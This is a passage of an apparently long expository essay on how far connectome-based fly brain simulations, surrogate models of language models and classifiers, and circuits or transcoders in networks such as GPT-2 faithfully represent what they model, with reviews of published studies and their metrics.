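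They began with feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping their overall distribution the same, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. So this model's behavior depends heavily on its wiring, which may not be true of the sphinx.

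A random shuffle is still a fairly lenient control. It scatters the strong connections across the whole brain, so a pathway that is strong overall in the fly may become weak. Shuffling the strengths only within each region would better test how much their exact values matter. Readjusting the free parameter for each shuffled network would also make the comparison fairer.

The main test used optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in both the model and live flies, and checked whether the proboscis lifted.

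| | Lifted in live flies | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but always predicting "no lifting" would have been right about 92 (87%). The model's 11 positive predictions are much stronger evidence, because 10 were correct even though only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis. The chance of getting at least 10 right by picking 11 types at random is less than one in a billion.

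The model also did well when the researchers switched neurons off. It predicted that silencing any of six types would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and silencing five of them did. It predicted no such effect for five other types, and four had none. It did less well on sugar. Earlier experiments had identified five types that flies need to respond to sugar, and only three met the model's criterion for a substantial effect.

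Some predictions contradicted what researchers would have expected. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. In live flies, activating them reduced the response to a weak sugar solution but did not eliminate the response to a strong one. Counting synapses would also have misled researchers about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae have 103 and 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings confirmed it.

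Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. This is probably the source of Andregg's "91% behavior accuracy". If so, the figure describes a brain model without a body, mostly with one type of neuron activated at a time, and not the behavior of Eon's virtual fly. The agreement falls to 84% without the 106-type experiment, in which most of the correct answers were "no".

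### Signals that the wiring does not show

Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it did not do so in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by releasing the feeding circuit from inhibition. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so there was no inhibition to release.

Activating or silencing another neuron type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in real flies, but the model predicted neither effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between cells without a synapse. They reduced the activity of a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea, and the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This is good evidence that the model failed here because it omits a specific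 mechanism, which could not be inferred from its overall score of 91%.

Researchers have studied this kind of signaling more systematically in the worm. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated individual neurons with light and recorded the responses of others across the worm's head. Their measurements of how signals traveled in 23,433 pairs of neurons differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that signaling outside the synapses caused part of the difference.

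The wiring diagram does not include neuropeptide signals, and tracing the synapses more carefully would not have revealed them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of which neurons could communicate through neuropeptides, based on which genes each cell uses and which receptors respond to which molecules. The network is dense, and biologists have hardly studied several of its most connected neurons. The worm connectome that drove the fly body was therefore an incomplete model even of a worm.

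Some behaviors may not depend on these signals. Randi and colleagues measured how activity spreads, and two brains could differ in that but still control some behavior equally well. The fly model omits all neuropeptides and still gets most of its predictions about feeding right. But it also has no variable for hunger, and a well-fed fly may ignore sugar that a hungry one would eat. If an experiment used only hungry flies, hunger would appear not to matter, just as air pressure appears not to matter when the kettle is only boiled by the sea.

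### A visual system trained on a task

Like Brunton's team, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained their model in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, but they tested it on something they hadn't trained it to do. They built a network of 45,669 neurons, of 64 types, that follows the wiring of the motion-detecting part of the fly's brain. They gave neurons of the same type the same properties, which reduced the number of free parameters to 734. They then adjusted these parameters, without using recordings of neural activity, until the network could estimate how things were moving in video clips.

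This model also has a trained decoder, which converts the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion, but it has safeguards that the sphinx lacks. Lappalainen and colleagues deliberately gave the decoder only the activity at the present moment. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the simulated neurons have to make that comparison. The researchers also checked that the complete model performed better than the decoder alone, and better than models whose neurons had random properties.

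The researchers trained 50 models that had the same wiring but reached different parameters, then compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies of fly neurons. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, others when it gets darker. The models' median prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had established it, and the single best model was correct for 30. The models also predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion in particular directions, as experiments had shown.

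Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the information to see which predictions depended on them:

| Information in the model | Brighter or darker | Sensitive to direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on the task | good | good | good |
| Full wiring, random neuron properties | good | poor | poor |
| Which neurons connect and with what sign, but not how many synapses; trained | good | good | poor |
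| Only which cell types connect; trained | poor | poor | poor |

Models not trained on the task also did well on the 32 cell types, so that result is evidence about the wiring and the signs of the connections. Predicting which neurons would detect motion required training, and predicting their preferred direction also required the synapse counts. Without these controls, it would have been natural to attribute the result for the 32 cell types, the most striking one, partly to training.

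Nobody fitted the parameters to the recordings, so they could not have been adjusted to compensate for errors in the model. The agreement is therefore similar in kind to Hodgkin and Huxley's prediction of the impulse from voltage-clamp data, although many of the fly predictions were only about categories such as brighter or darker. The model leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and the chemicals that modify their activity, and apparently predicts these preferences correctly without them. It may need them to predict how a neuron's response changes when the fly starts to walk or gets hungry. One cell type, Tm4, responded the wrong way to small flashes even in the best group of models.

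### Nearly equal performance from opposite mechanisms

Success at the task alone would not have singled out the right model. The 50 models fell into three groups according to how one kind of T4 neuron, T4c, responded to motion. In real flies T4c prefers upward motion. This is the average error on the task for each group:

| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
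| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

A model with T4c tuned backward was only about 0.4% worse at estimating motion. The decoder can compensate because a reliable signal of downward motion is as useful as one of upward motion. Models with lower error tended to have more realistic neurons, so task performance is some guide to the mechanism. But with differences this small, a researcher who trained just one model that did the task well would have little reason to trust its prediction of T4c's tuning.

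The two groups of models with a preferred direction also differed in Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c. Their preferences for brighter and darker spots were swapped between the groups. If an experimenter records T4c and discards the models that get its direction wrong, the remaining models also have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, even if those cells were never recorded.

In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how many neurons an experimenter would generally have to record. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarizes their theoretical finding that a fixed wiring diagram is often compatible with many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to decide among them. Suppose, for example, that a network has 1,000 neurons, and the models that fit its wiring differ only in three unknown quantities,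 each of which affects hundreds of neurons. Three well-chosen recordings could then determine all three quantities, and with them the activity of the other 997 neurons.

This works only if one of the candidate models is close to the truth. If the real network also uses neuropeptides and none of the models does, the model that best fits the recordings will still be wrong and may fail as soon as conditions change. Predicting the activity of every neuron is also easier than finding the true value of every parameter. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters uniquely, and they call for experiments that activate or silence particular neurons.

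Sparse wiring also helps. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its connections and its task. When the networks had only 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between real and reconstructed activity was 0.85. With 80%, it was 0.38, because there were many more unknown connection strengths to estimate. When they also had rough measurements of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 regardless of the network's density. One of the sphinx's reviewers had asked how much biological data a model needs before its results mean anything. These figures suggest that the answer depends on how much the data leave for training to determine.

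### Simulations that include the nerve cord

Newer connectomes include the nerve cord, so researchers can now study walking without relying entirely on a trained decoder or ready-made controllers. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (2026) comes from the same laboratories as the sphinx. In it, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues simulated the wiring of the nerve cord and activated its descending neurons to find which ones would make the leg motor neurons fire rhythmically. The strongest was DNg100, which biologists already knew as a command neuron for walking. By removing neurons from the simulation, the team reduced the rhythm-generating circuit to three cells, two excitatory and one inhibitory.

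The simulation would have been easy to discredit if it had identified a neuron unrelated to walking. It also identified three cells that experimenters can look for and silence, whereas a realistic video of a walking fly gives them nothing so specific to test.

A team at Janelia has connected the nerve cord to a simulated body in much more detail than Eon did. Xu (2026) describes the model, which the team presented at a neuroscience conference in November, in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movement"). The team linked each of the 96 muscles in the fly's legs to the motor neurons that make it contract, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When the team cued the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to that in live flies making the same movement. Activating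 those neurons while the simulated fly walked forward made it turn.

Both results concern what happens inside the model, and nothing inside the sphinx could be compared with a fly. They would be more convincing with the control that Shiu and colleagues used. If the team shuffled the connection strengths in the nerve cord, retrained the model in the same way and still found the same pattern in the descending neurons, the resemblance would have to come from the body or the training.

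## Surrogates that match a language model's or classifier's answers

The Janelia team could compare its model's internal activity with recordings from live flies. Researchers usually can't make a similar comparison for commercial language models, because companies let them send text and read the reply, sometimes with the probabilities of a few possible next words, but give no access to the network's internal activity. Some researchers therefore study a surrogate, a simpler or more accessible model that gives much the same answers, and apply what they find to the original. The surrogate may share none of the original's internal workings, so they need to know which findings the matching answers justify applying to the original.

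### A simple model of one answer at a time

Surrogates were common in interpretability before today's language models existed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used them to explain classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Their method, LIME, explains one decision at a time. Suppose a classifier has put a message from an online discussion group into some category. LIME deletes random sets of words from the message, often thousands of times, and records the classifier's output for each altered version. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs:

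g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d.

Here z₁ is 1 if the first word is still in the message and 0 if it is gone, and so on for the other words. Versions closer to the original message count more in the fit, and all but a few of the weights must be zero. The explanation consists of the words with nonzero weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only that their surrogate matches the classifier near a single input, since a word that matters in one message may not matter in another. They also pointed out that the method cannot explain some classifiers. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of important patches can explain this, because the tint covers the whole photograph. A classifier may also behave too irregularly for a weighted sum to match it even near a single input, though the user can measure how well the sum fits.

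LIME can still expose problems that an accuracy score does not show. One classifier in the 2016 paper distinguished messages about atheism from those about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. But when LIME was used to explain one of its decisions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The held-out messages came from the same collection, so the headers were just as useful for classifying them.

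The weighted sum could show this because Ribeiro and colleagues had fitted it to the classifier's responses to altered text. An explanation taken from a different model is not based on those responses.

### Borrowing an explanation from a cheaper model

Cost is one reason to use a different model anyway. A LIME explanation may take 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost over $100. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the explanations on cheap open models instead. They measured each explanation's fidelity, which is how well it predicts the expensive model's responses to altered inputs. They report that the cheap models' explanations had over 90% of the fidelity of those computed on the expensive model, at about 11% of the cost.

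The 90% figure partly reflects how Liu and colleagues selected cases. They use a cheap model for a task only if its explanations pass a statistical test for reaching 90% of the target's fidelity, and they skip any input on which the two models give different answers. This screening is sensible, but it means the figure doesn't apply to unscreened open models.

*AttriBoT* (2024) keeps the surrogate closer to its target by using a small model from the same family as the large one and having it assess the large model's response instead of writing its own. The two models' estimates of which parts of the text mattered were then highly correlated.

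### Same answers, different sentences

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well explanations carry over between models without such screening. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't provide probabilities. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 prompts that each contain a passage and a true-or-false question about it.

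For each prompt x, they calculated the model's log-odds, which express both its answer and its confidence:

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x).

If a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, the log-odds of "true" are the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Swapping the probabilities makes the log-odds about −2.2, and equal probabilities make them zero.

They then deleted one sentence at a time and recalculated the log-odds. The leave-one-out attribution of sentence i is the resulting difference:

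a_i(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i).

If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.2 to 0.4, the sentence's attribution is 1.8, so it is strong evidence for "true". A negative attribution means the sentence favored "false".

Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement between two models by r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line function of the other's can account for. Across the 55 pairs, the median r² was 0.72 for log-odds and 0.45 for attributions. Attributions agreed less than log-odds in every pair. For two closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models, r² was 0.96 for log-odds and 0.83 for attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.17.

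Random variation explains very little of the disagreement. Hosted models can give slightly different probabilities when someone repeats a prompt, but repeated runs showed that this variation alone would still allow an r² of at least 0.91 for every pair. Two models can also appear to agree without responding to what a sentence says. For example, deleting the question tends to weaken any model's answer. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled attributions among segments that played the same part in prompts with the same answers, r² was still 0.18. For sentences from the passage alone, r² was 0.40 with the real attributions and 0.02 with the shuffled ones, so the models agree about the evidence to some extent, but far from completely.

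An attribution is computed only from the model's outputs for the original prompt and for the prompt with a sentence deleted. Two models with the same log-odds on all these prompts would therefore have identical attributions. If their attributions differ, their outputs must differ too, but a comparison on unaltered prompts can easily miss this. Suppose a surrogate's log-odds equal the target's plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the target's log-odds have a standard deviation of 5 across prompts. Then r² between the two models' log-odds is 25/26, or 0.96. But if the effects of deleting a sentence have a standard deviation of only 1, r² for attributions is 1/3, because each attribution includes the errors in two outputs.

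### When both models answer correctly

Part of the agreement in log-odds is just agreement on whether the answer is "true" or "false". Suppose two models both have log-odds around 5 when the answer is "true" and around −5 when it is "false", with independent random variation of about 1 in each. Because the variation is independent, r² is zero within the "true" questions and within the "false" questions. But r² across all the questions is 0.92 if there are equal numbers of each.

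Something like this happens with real models. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² for log-odds is 0.66 over all prompts, but 0.42 among those whose correct answer is "true" and 0.35 among the others. The medians over all pairs show the same pattern:

| BoolQ prompts | r² for log-odds | r² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
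| Both models correct | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Both models correct, answer is "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Both models correct, answer is "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Separating the prompts by answer hardly affects attributions, because any fixed difference between the log-odds of "true" and "false" prompts cancels in the subtraction. The gap in the first row therefore narrows or disappears. It reverses among prompts that have the same answer and that both models answer correctly, where the models' sentence attributions correlate more strongly than their log-odds. Some of this reversal comes from the selection, because keeping only log-odds with the same sign reduces their variation, which tends to lower their correlation.

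The contrast between 0.72 and 0.45 is weak evidence that models agree on answers more than on reasons, because the two figures don't measure agreement on the same scale. The 0.45 is better evidence by itself, since noise would have allowed a figure above 0.9. Matching answers are still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs of models that ranked high for agreement in log-odds also tended to rank high for agreement in attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

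### Attention patterns that match almost everywhere

With open models, researchers can also compare internal activity. Many look at attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different parts of the text. Attention weights measure how much each part contributes at that step, and people often read them as a sign of what the model relied on.

The five open models that Chlenski and colleagues examined had very similar attention patterns, with a median r² of 0.90. Even the smallest model, whose answers agreed poorly with the other models' answers, had much the same pattern. Yet one model's attention weights accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. That figure is low partly because attention weights can't be negative and attributions can. When the researchers ignored the signs, it rose to 20%, or 14% for passage sentences alone. Anyone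 who chose a surrogate because its attention matched the target's would have learned little about which sentences drive the target's answers.

Another internal measurement, how far the network's final internal state moves when a sentence is deleted, did better. This distance in one model accounted for over 40% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions for passage sentences. The models agreed much less on the direction of the movement, which determines whether the answer shifts toward "true" or "false".

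### Which of GPT-4o's answers an open model can explain

The averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and measured how often the two models had the same most influential passage sentence. In the third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most strongly on a single sentence, the models agreed 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. In that top third, guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question 63% of the time.

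This screening needs only the surrogate, and it gave similar results for five other closed or hosted models. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help, because a model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence. The screening worked much better when Qwen answered "true". A passage usually states a true answer somewhere, but an answer may be "false" because of something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal.

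The surrogate did badly on mistakes that only the target made. Among the prompts in Qwen's top third, when a target was wrong and Qwen made the same mistake, they shared a most influential sentence 66–80% of the time, depending on the target. When the target was wrong but Qwen was right, this fell to 40–49%, no better than on the prompts that the screening would have excluded. Mistakes are often what people most want to explain, and an open model may only help explain the ones it also makes.

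A surrogate that works for one kind of change may also fail for another. In a further test, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's text, and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely (r² = 0.84), but r² for the shifts was at most 0.10.

### From an accurate model to a claim about structure

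Scientists face the same problem when they train a network to predict a natural phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference is invalid, however good the network and the explanation are. They call a model reliable if its predictions agree with the phenomenon's outcomes, and an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Neither criterion compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so meeting both cannot show that they work in the same way.

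Their argument uses three cases, and the model's success extends further in each. The first is a real study from 2021, in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but they relied partly on the markers that show which side of the body is which. These markers differed between sick and healthy patients because their images came from different sources. Swapping the markers between images changed the networks' outputs, so the explanation that pointed to the markers was faithful. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half of their performance.

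Now suppose that a misleading feature is present at every hospital, perhaps because radiographers position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that recognizes the position will then make the same predictions as one that recognizes the disease on every image anyone can collect, and no amount of validation will distinguish the two. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would be enough to distinguish them. The researchers would have to create that case deliberately, by altering an image or positioning all patients alike, and they would need to know something about the disease to do it. The same difficulty arose with the toy system in which one variable reached 3 only under a drug.

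In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no misleading feature. But two such models could still work differently inside, as the adding machine and the stored list do, and then a faithful explanation of at most one of them could describe the phenomenon's own structure. A scientist with the right model would be right only by luck, because the wrong model would have fit the evidence equally well.

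Oh and Jin accept that when a modeler builds the right structure into a model from the start, an explanation of that model may correctly describe the phenomenon. But they point out that the structure came from the modeler's prior knowledge and not from the match. For example, the wiring in Lappalainen and colleagues' fly vision model came from electron microscopy. Built-in structure may also fix which parts the model has and how they connect, but leave open how each part works.

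The argument seems right about internal structure. Oh and Jin also apply it to counterfactual structure, meaning how the outcome would change if the input changed, and there it is less convincing. In medicine, a model's input may be a picture of the patient, and changing the picture doesn't change the disease. But a language model's prompt causes its answer, and anyone with access can edit the prompt. A surrogate that matched the target on every prompt would therefore correctly predict the effect of any edit. Real surrogates fall well short of a perfect match, but researchers can test claims about the effects of edits directly on the target, as Chlenski and colleagues did.

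### Uses that need only prediction

Reliabilist philosophers answer this argument by holding that a dependable process can justify a belief even if nobody knows how the process works. Juan Durán has defended a view of this kind for computer models. On this view, if a model has repeatedly predicted correctly, we have good reason to believe its next prediction, whether or not the model shares any structure with its target. Oh and Jin agree, as long as the belief is about the prediction and not the mechanism.

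A good match is thus enough for someone who needs the output and will use the model under conditions like those of the tests. For example, a brain–computer interface can use a patient's neural activity to move a cursor. If the cursor goes where the patient intends, the interface's internal workings don't have to resemble the brain's, although it will need retesting if the patient's condition or the electrodes change.

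A surrogate can also suggest things to try on the target. Liu and colleagues used explanations from cheap models to decide which examples to remove from long GPT-4o prompts, and the shorter prompts worked as well as the originals. A wrong explanation does little harm here, because the user can test the shortened prompt on GPT-4o before relying on it. Oh and Jin say an explanation of an accurate model may similarly provide a scientific hypothesis, but it needs support from existing theory or a new experiment even to count as a serious candidate.

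Predicting the target's answers is not enough to show what will happen after a change inside it, such as further training or the removal of a component. An auditor also needs more than prediction to determine whether a closed model reached an acceptable answer for an unacceptable reason.

### Can the best predictor identify a known network?

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well their internal activity predicts that of real neurons, and treat the top-ranked network as the best model of the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this reasoning by replacing the brain with artificial vision networks whose architecture (the kinds of layers and how they connect) they already knew. They then checked whether the ranking identified that architecture.

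The candidates had six different architectures. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target but was usually trained from a different random start. The researchers showed 3,200 images to all the networks and used linear regression to predict the activity of 3,000 of the target's units from each candidate's activity. The conditions were better than in any experiment on a brain, because there was no noise and the right architecture was always among the candidates.

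The right architecture scored highest for most of the target's layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers in three of the networks. When the target was ResNet18, in which signals travel only forward, the highest score for some layers went to CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might have taken it as evidence of feedback. Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares which images the two networks treat as similar. The right architecture always scored highest on CKA, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

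Researchers rarely have a candidate with exactly the brain's architecture, so Han and colleagues also ran the comparison without an exact match. They tested whether the scores could still distinguish convolutional networks from transformers, two broad types of network that combine information across an image in different ways. The scores of the 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers overlapped for almost all the target layers, so a researcher who tried only a few networks could easily have picked the wrong type.

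The networks' scores on real brains are even closer together. In three of four areas of monkey visual cortex, the scores of very different networks had a standard deviation below 0.03. The exception was the first visual area, where networks built to imitate its known properties did clearly better. AlexNet, an early vision network, predicted the monkey's neurons at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The other AlexNet shares its architecture and the monkey's brain does not, so the score must be near the limit of what it can show about architecture.

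### More data, more flexible fits

Han and colleagues used noiseless targets, which left open how much real, noisy data would help. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, studied this with human judgments in which a person saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million of these judgments, using a linear transformation that could reweight and mix each network's internal features. Several networks then predicted the judgments almost as well as the inconsistency between people allows, and none was significantly best.

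They then used each fitted network to generate artificial judgments, as variable as the human ones, and fitted all 20 networks to these from scratch. The network that had generated the judgments should have predicted new ones best. It did so less than half the time with 100,000 trials, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The mistakes were systematic, since one network was repeatedly the best predictor of judgments that others had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable features did not help.

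The linear transformation was largely responsible, because it moved all the networks' representations toward the human judgments, and so toward one another. When Avitan and Golan restricted it, they could identify the right network more often, but the networks predicted the human judgments less well. The trained decoder in the digital sphinx presents a similar problem. Avitan and Golan also note that real experiments are harder than their simulations, because the true mechanism is not among the candidates. They caution that their figures apply to behavior and may not carry over to neural recordings.

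Negative controls show that some high scores depend little on the brain. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained language models to make their internal activity more like human brain scans. The similarity score rose from 0.095 to about 0.34. But training toward targets without the brain's actual pattern reached 83–92% of the final score, so the brain data added only about 0.03. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) compared trained vision networks with untrained ones, whose connections were still random. In some cases, both predicted activity in the human visual cortex about equally well.

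Nakamura and colleagues could still tell such networks apart by looking at which patterns of brain activity each one predicted. They identified the patterns that recurred when the same person saw the same image again, then checked which of these each network captured, using predictions from other people's brains as a reference. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) also separates models with equivalent scores. It tests whether a model's similarity to different brain regions follows the same pattern as the regions' similarity to one another.

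Changing the images can also help. Han and colleagues found that natural images distinguished architectures better than textures and noise did, and they suggested designing images on which particular architectures should respond differently. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tests a version of this idea in simulation. For all three kinds of image in the study, images chosen to make the candidate models disagree identified the data-generating model more often than random images did.

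## Simplified copies of a network's internals: circuits and transcoders

Researchers who can read and change a network's internal activity can build a simpler model out of the network itself. They can keep a small set of its parts, called a circuit, and disable the rest, or they can replace a layer with a transcoder, which learns to give the same outputs while using only a few of its units at a time. Either way, they can interfere with whatever they left out and see what happens, which they cannot do with a closed model, but they mostly score the simplified copy by its outputs.

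### Disabling everything outside a circuit

A language model such as GPT-2 consists mainly of attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process the information at each word. Each part takes the sum of earlier parts' outputs as input and adds its own output to that sum. Researchers draw this as a graph, with an edge from each part to every later part that receives its output. The graph for the smallest GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges.

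The best-known circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, performs a task called indirect object identification. The model should continue the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit contains the parts of the model that supposedly make "Mary" more likely than "John".

A network can't run with gaps in it, so something has to take the place of each omitted part's output. Researchers call this replacement ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, review the options, including these:

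| Replacement for a part's output | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Zeros | everything the part contributes |
| Its average output over similar prompts | whatever varies between those prompts |
| Its output on a different prompt | whatever differs between the two prompts |

Every prompt in Wang's task calls for a name, so averaging a part's output over these prompts preserves the information that a name should come next. A circuit can therefore omit the parts that compute this information and still pass a test that replaces their outputs with averages. Replacing the outputs with zeros would remove the information, but it can also push the network into states it never normally enters, so a poor score may reflect this disruption more than a missing mechanism.

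None of these tests quite matches the definition of conditional irrelevance, under which the model's variables stay fixed while the omitted ones take every compatible value. Ablation tests only one replacement at a time, and the parts inside the circuit don't stay fixed because they recompute their outputs from the altered inputs.

The usual score compares margins. A network gives each possible next word a number called a logit, and its margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The score is

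100 × (circuit's margin) / (full network's margin).

If "Mary" leads the wrong name by 4 in the full network and by 3 in the circuit, the score is 75%. A score above 100% means that the right name has a larger lead in the circuit than in the full network, and a negative score usually means that the wrong name leads in the circuit.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% after replacing the outputs of whole parts with averages, at particular word positions. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit but replaced outputs along individual edges, which fits the original hypothesis better, and the median score rose well above 100%. Other reasonable choices gave scores below zero.

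A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after dividing its margin by the full network's. Suppose the full network's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the average margins gives 98%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives lower scores on the real prompts too, but hides how much scores vary between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first, as in the sentence about John and Mary.

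Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network whose program they knew, because a compiler had written it into the weights. The network outputs the proportion of letters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every text. Zeroing this edge destroys information that the program uses, but replacing the edge's output with its output on another text changes nothing. An earlier study had counted the edge as part of the true circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods made mistakes. Those methods tested edges by swapping outputs between texts. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit that is correct for swaps, all three methods could recover it perfectly.

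Newer models show the same sensitivity. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested twelve circuits from several families of models. All twelve scored at least 0.91 out of 1 when outputs were replaced with those from other prompts. When outputs were replaced with zeros, scores ranged from 0.24 for a circuit in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for one in Phi-2, both on indirect object identification.

Some tests also keep more of the network than the circuit includes. If a circuit includes one edge leaving an attention head, many researchers keep every edge leaving that head. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the edges the circuit omits don't matter.

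### Different circuits with perfect scores

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used a network small enough to try every possible circuit. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activity. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

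They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might be carrying them out. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which swap internal states between runs, and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but did not bring it close to one.

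XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit passes if it gets four answers right, and unsurprisingly many do. A language model's task is usually more demanding. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, a task with richer data, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. After twenty such searches, the circuits had 11 edges in common.

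Those 11 edges alone, however, were enough to choose the right name over 90% of the time, and a chain of three edges was enough 87% of the time. The circuits therefore seem to differ mostly in edges that are barely needed to choose between the two names. Chen and colleagues answer that even the three edges are dispensable, because when they searched for circuits for one sentence pattern at a time, they found good ones that used none of the three.

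Requiring circuits to reproduce more of the behavior also rules out many of the alternatives, but not all. With another search method, some pairs of circuits overlapped by only 6% when they just had to choose the right name. When they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, every pair overlapped by at least 34%.

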